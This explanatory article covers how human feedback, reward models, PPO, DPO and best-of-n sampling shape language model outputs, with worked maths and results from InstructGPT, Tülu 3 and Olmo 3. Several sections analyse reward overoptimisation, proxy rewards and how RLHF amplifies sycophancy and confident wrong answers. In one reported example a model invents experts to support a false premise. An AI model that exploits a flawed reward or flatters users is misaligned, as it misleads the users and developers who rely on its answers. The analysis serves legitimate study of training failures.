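# How human feedback and reward models shape the quality of language model outputs, and where quality stays unreliable

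## What are the training signals, and what does "quality" mean here?

Given a passage of text, a language model computes how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. To write a response, it picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the response is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models trained in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of existing text. During post-training, developers adjust it using signals about which responses are good. These signals may come from human judges, other models or automatic tests. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant and has made language models far easier to use, but researchers suspect that it also causes some of assistants' failures.

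### From predicting text to answering people

In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert says pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of text from web pages, books, code and documents. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and a wide range of skills, but pretraining rewards only likely continuations, which can be of little use to someone with a question.

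*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a strong base model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a fully post-trained model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped. Both outputs contain the right answer. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If someone asks GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting the pattern of a random web page.

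*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes an objective mismatch between pretraining, which captures the statistics of language, and the user, who wants a particular task done. Nobody can write most users' goals as a formula, so a model usually can't be trained on them directly. The paper gives the example of a request for something funny.

So developers approach the goal in stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the classic version to turn GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers, who first wrote good responses to prompts. For the Moon prompt, a labeller might write three simple sentences about astronauts and a rocket. The team then trained the base model to predict such responses, over about 13,000 prompts. This is supervised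 fine-tuning (SFT), and it uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, on much more selective text. Afterwards the model reliably treats a question as something to answer.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that training a model to imitate examples doesn't distinguish between important and unimportant errors. If the labeller wrote that the astronauts collected rocks, "gathered rocks" and "collected diamonds" each differ from the example by one word, and the training objective doesn't treat the second as the more serious mistake. The model also learns to copy the poor examples along with the good ones.

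In the next stage, people judge responses instead of writing them. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to the Moon prompt. One might be that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back so that everyone could see, which is close to what InstructGPT wrote, according to Axios. Another might describe the lunar module's descent engine. With a six-year-old in mind, a labeller prefers the first. Each such judgment is a preference comparison. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers four to nine responses at a time and turned each ranking into comparisons between every pair of responses.

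Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, which is much of the appeal of comparisons. But the preferred response is only judged better than the alternatives shown; it may still be wrong, and sometimes all the responses are. Lambert adds that comparisons are most useful when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, since each model has its own writing habits.

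People cannot judge every response in a long training run, so developers train a reward model on the comparisons. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered to take a prompt and a response and output a single number. Developers train it to give the higher number to the response that the labeller preferred. Ouyang and colleagues used comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Only the differences between scores matter. Adding ten points to every score would not change the model's predictions, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself.

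The last stage is reinforcement learning, where the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy receives the Moon prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from the reference policy, which here is the model after supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty preserves some variety in the outputs and keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

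Other signals are now used alongside this one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the response with a known answer or running software tests. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and the reward depends on how many of them a response meets. An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares responses in place of a person. According to Lambert's lecture, much of the feedback in what people still call RLHF now comes from such models.

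Training recipes have grown accordingly. Lambert's *Training Overview* reports that Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. In 2026, several developers first train specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then train one final model to learn the skills of all of them. The companies behind the leading assistants publish much less. Anthropic (2026) says Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained and then underwent "substantial post-training" towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, but this description does not specify the mix of signals.

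The balance between pretraining and post-training has also shifted. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described feedback training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. Lambert finds that view sensible for light post-training but increasingly wrong for the newest models, which developers train with far more reinforcement learning.

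### Where the method came from

RLHF began with Atari games and simulated robots, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or define, such as a backflip by a robot with a non-human body. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while using it to train the robot. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues developed it on a single task, summarising Reddit posts. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the varied requests of OpenAI's customers, which included stories, brainstorming, questions, rewriting and code. Their three-step method became the standard, and OpenAI released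 ChatGPT later that year.

### The parts of quality

Researchers who have tried to measure the quality of answers have usually divided it into several properties. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to rate summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence as well as overall. Ouyang and colleagues collected an overall rating from 1 to 7 plus eleven yes-or-no judgments, including whether the response attempted the right task and whether it made something up. For a general assistant, it is useful to distinguish six properties: correctness, calibration, following instructions, usefulness, clarity, and consistency over repeated tries.

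Correctness, the plainest of them, means that the statements are true and the reasoning is sound. Calibration is how well the confidence of an answer matches how often such answers are right, and it includes abstention, or declining to answer when the model has no good basis for one. A new model can improve in correctness without clearly improving in calibration. Anthropic tested its models on factual questions in 41 subjects, with no way to look anything up, and counted correct answers, errors and abstentions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more correct answers than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, but also made slightly more errors, which means it abstained less often. Anthropic's combined score, which weighs right answers against wrong ones, is higher for the newer model. A user who acts on every answer without checking might weigh right and wrong answers differently.

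Models can also express too much uncertainty. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and discussed the cannonball's size, its velocity and the distance. They note that the pumpkin would most likely explode. They suspect their instructions caused the hedging, because they had told labellers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and labellers may have come to favour hedging for its own sake.

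Whether a response follows instructions is sometimes easy to check, but a response can follow them and still be poor in other ways. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letter but not whether the poem is any good. Usefulness is harder to judge because it depends on who is asking and why. The labellers for InstructGPT had mostly not written the prompts they judged and could not see how a response would be used, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Clarity is how easily the reader can understand the answer. The Moon answer about people taking pictures is clear to anyone and useful to a six-year-old, but an engineering student would get nothing from it.

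People tend to overlook consistency because they usually look at one response at a time. A policy is a distribution over responses, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next. Ouyang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3, asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, wrote four multiple-choice options and chose none. They note that it does answer the question about half the time. Average accuracy doesn't capture this kind of inconsistency. If one model always fails on the same tenth of the questions and another fails on any question one time in ten, both are right 90% of the time. Users can learn not to rely on the first model for its weak subjects, but they can't avoid the second model's errors this way.

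### Approval is not the same as quality

A preference comparison records which response a particular person liked better, under particular instructions and in the time available. Suppose someone asks how long the Apollo 11 astronauts spent walking on the Moon. One response is "About two and a half hours." The other is warmer and more detailed, but it wrongly says that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin explored the surface for some 21 hours. The lander was on the Moon for over 21 hours, but the astronauts spent most of that time inside it. A labeller who does not look this up could easily choose the second response. The reward model would then learn from this pair to favour detail and warmth over a bare number, and nothing in the comparison would show that the preferred response was wrong.

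Ouyang and colleagues give an example of an answer that is well written but wrong. They asked two models why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 produced gibberish about tasting the essence of enlightenment. InstructGPT wrote an orderly paragraph saying that "some experts" believe eating a sock helps the brain out of its altered state, and ended by admitting that hard scientific evidence was lacking. InstructGPT's answer is much better prose, but it accepts a false premise and invents experts to support it, and it is more likely to mislead a reader than gibberish is. The researchers picked the prompt to illustrate a failure, so the example doesn't show how often this happened. They suggest it happened because the training data contained few prompts with false premises, which could be the cause even if labellers didn't like such answers.

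Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers in the 2019 work on language models gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. For their own project, they wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and kept checking agreement. Labellers ended up agreeing with researchers about which summary was better in 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another in only 73%. This process brought labellers' judgements into line with researchers' judgements, but the agreement figure can't reveal errors that both groups miss.

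A developer's priorities can differ between training and testing. During training, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, they asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They explained that doing so during training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. They also acknowledged that the feedback reflected the preferences of a few dozen mostly English-speaking contractors, who followed OpenAI's instructions and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers.

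Training raises whatever the signal measures. The signal is a proxy reward, a stand-in for true quality, so training improves quality only to the extent that the two rise and fall together on the responses the model actually produces. This is hard to ensure, because a reward model can be accurate on the comparisons it was trained on and still score unfamiliar text wrongly. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that such errors are to be expected when the feedback covers so little of what a language model can write. Reinforcement learning then changes what the model writes, moving it towards text that no labeller ever compared. Christiano and colleagues had already met this problem in their work on robots and games, and they kept collecting new comparisons during training so that the policy could not exploit flaws in the learned reward. Automatic checks are limited in the same way, since software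 tests track correctness only on the inputs they cover, and a program can pass every test and still fail on the next input a user supplies.

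## How does a score change what the model writes?

In RLHF, a formula gives which responses become more common and by how much, based on their scores and on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives only three answers when asked how long the Apollo 11 astronauts walked on the Moon. Half the time it gives the right answer plainly, "About two and a half hours." Another 30% of the time it gives a hedged answer, "Possibly two and a half hours, but I'm not sure." The remaining 20% of the time it gives a confident but wrong answer of 21 hours. A real policy has far more possible responses, but the arithmetic is the same.

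### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

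P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a labeller will prefer either one. A response that leads by half a point has a 62% chance, one that leads by one point has 73%, and one that leads by three points has 95%. Equivalently, the difference in rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller will prefer one response to the other, as Ouyang and colleagues put it.

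Developers then adjust the reward model to make its average loss over all the comparisons as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. The gaps between scores don't grow forever, because raters disagree. If 73% of raters prefer the plain answer to the wrong one, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the gap is one point. A larger gap would add more loss from the other 27% than it removes from the 73%.

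For InstructGPT, each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept those from each prompt together. To test whether the scores matched new people's preferences, they split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

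The Bradley–Terry model can mispredict people's preferences. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. A group of raters with different tastes may not fit this pattern. When it doesn't, training finds the scores that fit the raters' choices best, but some of the reward model's predicted preferences will be wrong however much data it has.

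### Why training doesn't simply maximise the score

The obvious way to use the scores is to train the policy to get the highest average score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022) point out that, even with a perfect reward model, the best-scoring policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. That might be acceptable for the Moon question, but someone who asked for ten poems would get the same poem ten times. Korbak and colleagues note that researchers had already seen milder versions of this collapse in translation, summarisation and story writing, where the text became repetitive and less fluent.

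The penalty for drifting from the reference policy prevents this collapse, as well as keeping the policy near the kind of text that the reward model learned from. Write p(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives response y, and q(y) for the probability under the policy in training. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(q, p), where KL(q, p) = Σ q(y) · log(q(y) / p(y))

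The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from q. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as q puts more of its probability on responses that were rare under p.

Suppose the rewards for the three Moon answers are 1 for correct and plain, 0.5 for correct and hedged, and 0 for wrong and confident, and that β = 1. The unchanged reference policy has an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, with no penalty. Always giving the plain answer earns a reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is log(1 / 0.5) = 0.69 nats, so the total is 0.31, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.65. The best policy lies between these two.

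### The solution

The best policy has a simple form. Call it t, for target:

t(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by exp(r/β). Dividing by the total, Z, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The proof takes a few lines. Both terms of the objective are averages over responses drawn from q, so they combine into one:

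E[r(y) − β · log(q(y) / p(y))] = −β · E[log(q(y) / (p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)))]

By the definition of t, the product p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) equals Z · t(y). Putting that in gives

objective = β · log Z − β · KL(q, t)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when q and t are the same. So t is the one best policy, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly β times its KL divergence from t. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also derives a form of this result. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior belief about what to write, the reward as the evidence, and the target as the updated belief.

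Here is the calculation for the Moon question at two values of β.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | Result | Weight at β = 0.25 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × exp(1) = 1.359 | 66.2% | 0.5 × exp(4) = 27.30 | 91.9% |
| Correct, hedged | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 × exp(0.5) = 0.495 | 24.1% | 0.3 × exp(2) = 2.22 | 7.5% |
| Wrong, confident | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 × exp(0) = 0.200 | 9.7% | 0.2 × exp(0) = 0.20 | 0.7% |
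| Total (Z) | 1 | | 2.054 | | 29.72 | |

Errors fall from 20% to about 10% with the stronger penalty, and to under 1% with the weaker one. The hedged answer also becomes rarer, although it is correct and has a positive reward, because a response gains probability only if its reward is higher than β · log Z. At β = 1 that threshold is 0.72, and the hedged answer's reward is only 0.5.

Suppose raters like the confident answer and don't check it, so its reward is 1.5 instead of 0. At β = 1, its weight becomes 0.2 × exp(1.5) = 0.896, the total becomes 2.750, and errors rise to 0.896 / 2.750, or about 33%. At β = 0.25, where optimisation had nearly eliminated the error, the weight is now 0.2 × exp(6) = 80.69 out of a total of 110.20, and the error becomes the usual answer, at about 73%. The policy, the method and the other two rewards are the same as before.

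A modest bias among raters is enough to produce this. If the wrong answer scores half a point higher than the plain one, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 62% of raters prefer it, odds of about 1.65 to 1. The formula multiplies the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by these odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.25 that is the fourth power, which makes the wrong answer about 7.4 times more likely relative to the plain one than it was before training.

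Developers often set β much lower than this. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 in most of its reinforcement learning runs, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, on the expectation that these would be harder to overoptimise. A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because only the ratio r/β matters in the formula: doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. So β = 0.05 doesn't necessarily raise the raters' odds to the twentieth power, as a literal reading of the formula would suggest. Real training runs also stop well before they reach the target.

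### How PPO and DPO approach it

Reinforcement learning is needed even though the solution is known, because the solution contains Z, a sum over every possible response, which is too large to compute. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, whose vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens. Researchers can approximate the target for a single prompt by drawing many responses and reweighting them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) did this with 8,192 responses per prompt, but that takes far too much computation for an assistant that has to answer everyone. Training instead changes the model's parameters so that it produces something close to the target on the first try.

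Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO works in rounds, each with a fresh batch of scored responses. It subtracts the penalty, β · log(q/p), from each score, token by token. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected penalised reward, and the advantage is the actual penalised reward minus this estimate. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

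At the start of training on the Moon question, with the original rewards, the policy equals the reference policy, so there is no penalty. The average reward is 0.65, so the advantages are +0.35 for the plain answer, −0.15 for the hedged one and −0.65 for the wrong one. As the plain answer becomes more common, its penalty grows. The other two become rarer than under the reference policy, so their penalty turns into a bonus. At the target for β = 1, the penalised reward of all three is 0.72, so every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same balance using calculus.

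PPO adds a way to keep each round's update small. The advantages are calculated from responses the policy wrote before the update, so they become a poor guide once the policy has changed much. PPO therefore compares each token's new probability with its probability at the start of the round. With the usual setting, raising a token's probability by more than 20% does not improve the training objective any further. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it, because on one task the unrestricted updates left the robot much worse than random. The limit applies to each round separately, so many small updates can still take the policy far from the reference policy, and only the KL penalty discourages this.

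DPO skips both the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, arrived at it by rearranging the formula for the target to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β · log(t(y) / p(y)) + β · log Z

Z is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. In the difference, Z cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the policy itself into the reward model's loss:

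loss = −log σ(β · log(q(preferred) / p(preferred)) − β · log(q(rejected) / p(rejected)))

Each DPO step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The steps are largest when the policy's implied reward is higher for the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate. On the Moon question, if 73% of raters prefer the plain answer to the wrong one, the loss for that pair is lowest when the difference inside σ is 1. The first target in the table meets this condition, since log(0.662 / 0.5) − log(0.097 / 0.2) = 0.28 + 0.72 = 1.

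DPO and RLHF with PPO aim for the same policy, and a bias among raters shifts that policy in the same direction under either method. This equivalence depends on the Bradley–Terry model being correct and on having enough comparisons. In practice, the two methods can produce different models from the same data because DPO usually learns from a fixed set of responses, while PPO learns from scores on new responses that the policy writes during training.

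A real policy may also be unable to reach the target, because a language model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, while the formula treats each prompt separately and lets its probabilities take any values. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with tiny policies that choose each token based only on the previous one and are rewarded for producing a valid output. Under strong optimisation, nearly all the outputs became valid, but their variety almost vanished, and the trained policies ended up further from the intended distribution than other policies of the same kind. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this sort of failure, where training misses the target, from one where the target is wrong because the reward is wrong. A better algorithm can help only with the first. In the second Moon example, a policy that matched the target exactly would still give the wrong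 answer 73% of the time.

### Which properties become more common

People usually care about some property of responses, such as whether they are wrong, and not about the probability of one particular wording. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens to any such property. Let g(y) be 1 if a response has the property and 0 if it doesn't. (It can also be a quantity, such as the number of words.) Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) be the factor from the formula. Under the target, the average of g is E[g·w] / Z, where the average is now over responses from the reference policy. Z is the average of w over the same responses. Subtracting the old average of g gives

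change in g = (E[g·w] − E[g] · E[w]) / Z = Cov(g, w) / Z

Since Z is always positive, a property becomes more common exactly when its covariance with exp(r/β) under the reference policy is positive. This happens when responses with the property have a larger average value of exp(r/β) than responses without it.

For errors in the first Moon example at β = 1, E[g·w] is 0.2 and E[g] · E[w] is 0.2 × 2.054 = 0.411. The error rate therefore changes by (0.2 − 0.411) / 2.054, or about −10 percentage points. With the wrong answer's reward at 1.5, it changes by (0.896 − 0.550) / 2.750, or about +13 points. Both results match the direct calculation.

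Under the theorem, training can change a property that the reward model doesn't respond to, if that property tends to occur with one it does reward in the reference policy's responses. Suppose a reward model scores responses only on how well organised they are, and the reference policy's well-organised answers tend to be longer. Training will then make answers longer, although no rater asked for length. Similarly, errors can become more common without anyone preferring them, if the reward model favours fluency and the wrong answers to a prompt tend to be the fluent ones.

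When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately Cov(g, r) / β, so the property becomes more common if responses with it score higher on average than responses without it. In a study of sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues found that this difference in average score predicted whether selecting for reward made agreement with mistaken users more or less common.

Strong optimisation can reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple construction, which we can illustrate with numbers. Suppose half of all responses have some property and all score 1. Of the other half, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3. At β = 1, the share of responses with the property rises from 50% to 70%. At β = 0.25, it falls to 3%, because nearly all responses are now ones that score 3. If the property is a good one, this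 is one way that quality can improve under light optimisation and fall under heavy optimisation, so a test at one strength doesn't settle what will happen at another.

### Best-of-n

The same thing happens without any training when a developer samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Take a particular response, and let U be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than it does. It is selected if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability U^(n−1), and it could have been any of the n samples. Its probability is therefore multiplied by n · U^(n−1), and Shapira and colleagues obtain

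change in g = n · Cov(g, U^(n−1))

With n = 16, a response that outscores 99% of the others becomes about 14 times more common, and one that outscores half of them becomes about 2,000 times rarer. These changes depend only on how the responses rank, not on how far apart their scores are. Because U is at most 1, no response can become more than n times as common, whereas exp(r/β) has no such limit.

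The proof assumes that no two samples have the same score, which is reasonable for long responses but not for three canned answers. For the Moon question, it is simpler to calculate the error rate directly. If the wrong answer has the top score, best-of-n avoids it only when all n samples are correct. The error rate is then 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%, with four samples, and 97% with sixteen. If the wrong answer has the lowest score, best-of-n returns it only when all n samples are wrong. With four samples, the probability of this is 0.2^4, or about one in 600.

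### Where little changes

Feedback has its largest effect on prompts that the reference policy answers in different ways. Let f be the share of the reference policy's responses that have the property. For a yes-or-no property, Shapira and colleagues' result becomes

change in f = f · (1 − f) · (m1 − m0) / Z

where m1 is the average factor among responses with the property and m0 the average among those without it. The product f · (1 − f) is 0.25 when the policy is evenly split, 0.16 for the Moon question's 20% error rate, and 0.001 when only one answer in a thousand is wrong. In that last case, even with the reward that favours the wrong answer, errors at β = 1 rise only from 0.1% to 0.19%.

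Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident reference policy effectively eliminates the amplification. This is true for moderate optimisation, but errors still grow as β falls. In the same example, they reach 1.1% at β = 0.25 and 19% at β = 0.1. A large enough reward can amplify any response unless the reference policy gives it a probability of exactly zero, since multiplying zero by exp(r/β) still gives zero.

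The same factor limits how much the feedback can help. If the reference policy gives the right answer once in a thousand tries, and that answer scores one point more than the wrong ones, the target at β = 1 gives it about 2.7 times in a thousand. A good reward can make a policy give its better answers much more often, but only if the policy already gives them sometimes.

The rewards also have to differ enough. If the three Moon answers had rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0.98, the reward model would rank them correctly, but errors at β = 1 would fall only from 20% to 19.7%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the reward has low variance over the responses a policy is likely to give, algorithms like PPO make very slow progress, however accurate the reward model is. A perfectly accurate reward model can even train a policy more slowly than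 a much less accurate one that spreads its scores more widely. Experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters supported this. In some, a learned reward model gave better results than training directly on the reward that the researchers had defined as the truth. The paper also proves that a reward model that separates one policy's responses well may barely separate another's, so its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is not enough to predict how much it will change a given policy.

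## What has training on feedback improved?

According to the formula, training makes high-scoring responses more common, but only experiments can show whether those responses are also better. The first clear evidence came from summaries of Reddit posts.

### Early results with human judges

Training on human feedback improved summaries of Reddit posts in a study by Stiennon and colleagues. They used 123,169 posts whose posters had included their own summaries, kept to 24 to 48 tokens so that length would vary little, and collected 64,832 comparisons from labellers. After training on feedback, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

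The feedback models had this advantage partly because they wrote longer summaries, which can cover more. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback and imitation models. After adjusting for length, labellers still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the ones posters had written themselves about 65% of the time. Coverage improved most. One post came from a nervous 20-year-old who was about to cycle to the beach for his first date. The imitation model's summary mentioned the date and the beach, while the feedback model's also mentioned that he was cycling, that he was nervous and that it was his first date. The skill also carried over to news articles, which the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model summarised almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

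In the experiment, feedback clearly beat imitating the summaries Reddit users had written, but it might not have beaten imitating better ones. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of carefully written examples to test this.

InstructGPT extended the result to general requests. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and tested them on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

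Two other tests measure accuracy more directly. On tasks such as summarising, where a response should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3. Both comparisons are with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning, so they don't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the written examples.

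Some of the improvement was in following instructions. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it was no less toxic, and when asked to be toxic it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

Reinforcement learning also made the models worse at some standard tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Scores fell on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and on translation from French. Mixing in further training on the original pretraining text reduced all these losses, and the model then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but not on the other three. Increasing the KL penalty worked less well because it lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

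### What each stage adds

Some developers now publish a model's scores after every stage of post-training. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from their own base model and trained a "Think" version to write out long reasoning before answering. Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL), mostly with verifiable rewards.

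The preferences in these pipelines come largely from models. Tülu 3 relied on an AI judge. For Olmo 3 Think, the team took the preferred response from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the strong model's response is usually better.

| Model | Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | School maths (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
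| | Competition maths (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| | Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| | Chat, scored by an AI judge (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| | Code, solved within ten tries (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| | Factual recall (PopQA) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| | Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
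| | Code (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| | Checkable instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| | Chat, scored by an AI judge (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| | Factual recall (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 30.9 |
| | Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |

The table starts after SFT, so it leaves out what may be the largest step. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The base model answered 56% of GSM8K questions correctly on one try, while the Think model answered 92% correctly after SFT and 93% at the end of training. Nearly all of that gain came from SFT, in which the model learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked solutions and other responses written by two stronger reasoning models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which reports a newer open recipe, also credits SFT with bringing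 out much of the model's capability.

DPO gave Tülu 3 its broadest gains, especially in chat. Ettinger and colleagues also found that responses can be useful in comparisons even when training a model to copy them makes it worse. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had finished SFT and averaged 70.3 over ten tests. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered the average to 64.5, perhaps because those responses were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from. DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one, instead raised the average to 72.9.

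RL had its largest effect on skills that a program can check. Olmo's IFBench score nearly doubled, though the training prompts drew their constraints partly from IFBench's own training set, so the test closely resembled the training. Scores for chat and factual recall fell below their post-DPO levels. The chat score dropped from 74.2 after 750 steps of RL to 69.1 after 2,300, while most of the maths and instruction-following scores kept rising.

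Ettinger and colleagues tried different combinations of SFT, DPO and RL on the 7-billion-parameter model to see whether the stages duplicate each other. The average score was 70.1 after SFT alone, 71.9 with RL added, 72.7 with DPO added and 74.1 with both. These scores come from single runs, and some differences are small enough to be noise, since repeated evaluations of the same model typically vary by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval. Lambert and colleagues chose their data and settings based on results from the tests listed for Tülu 3, which probably inflated Tülu 3's scores on those tests.

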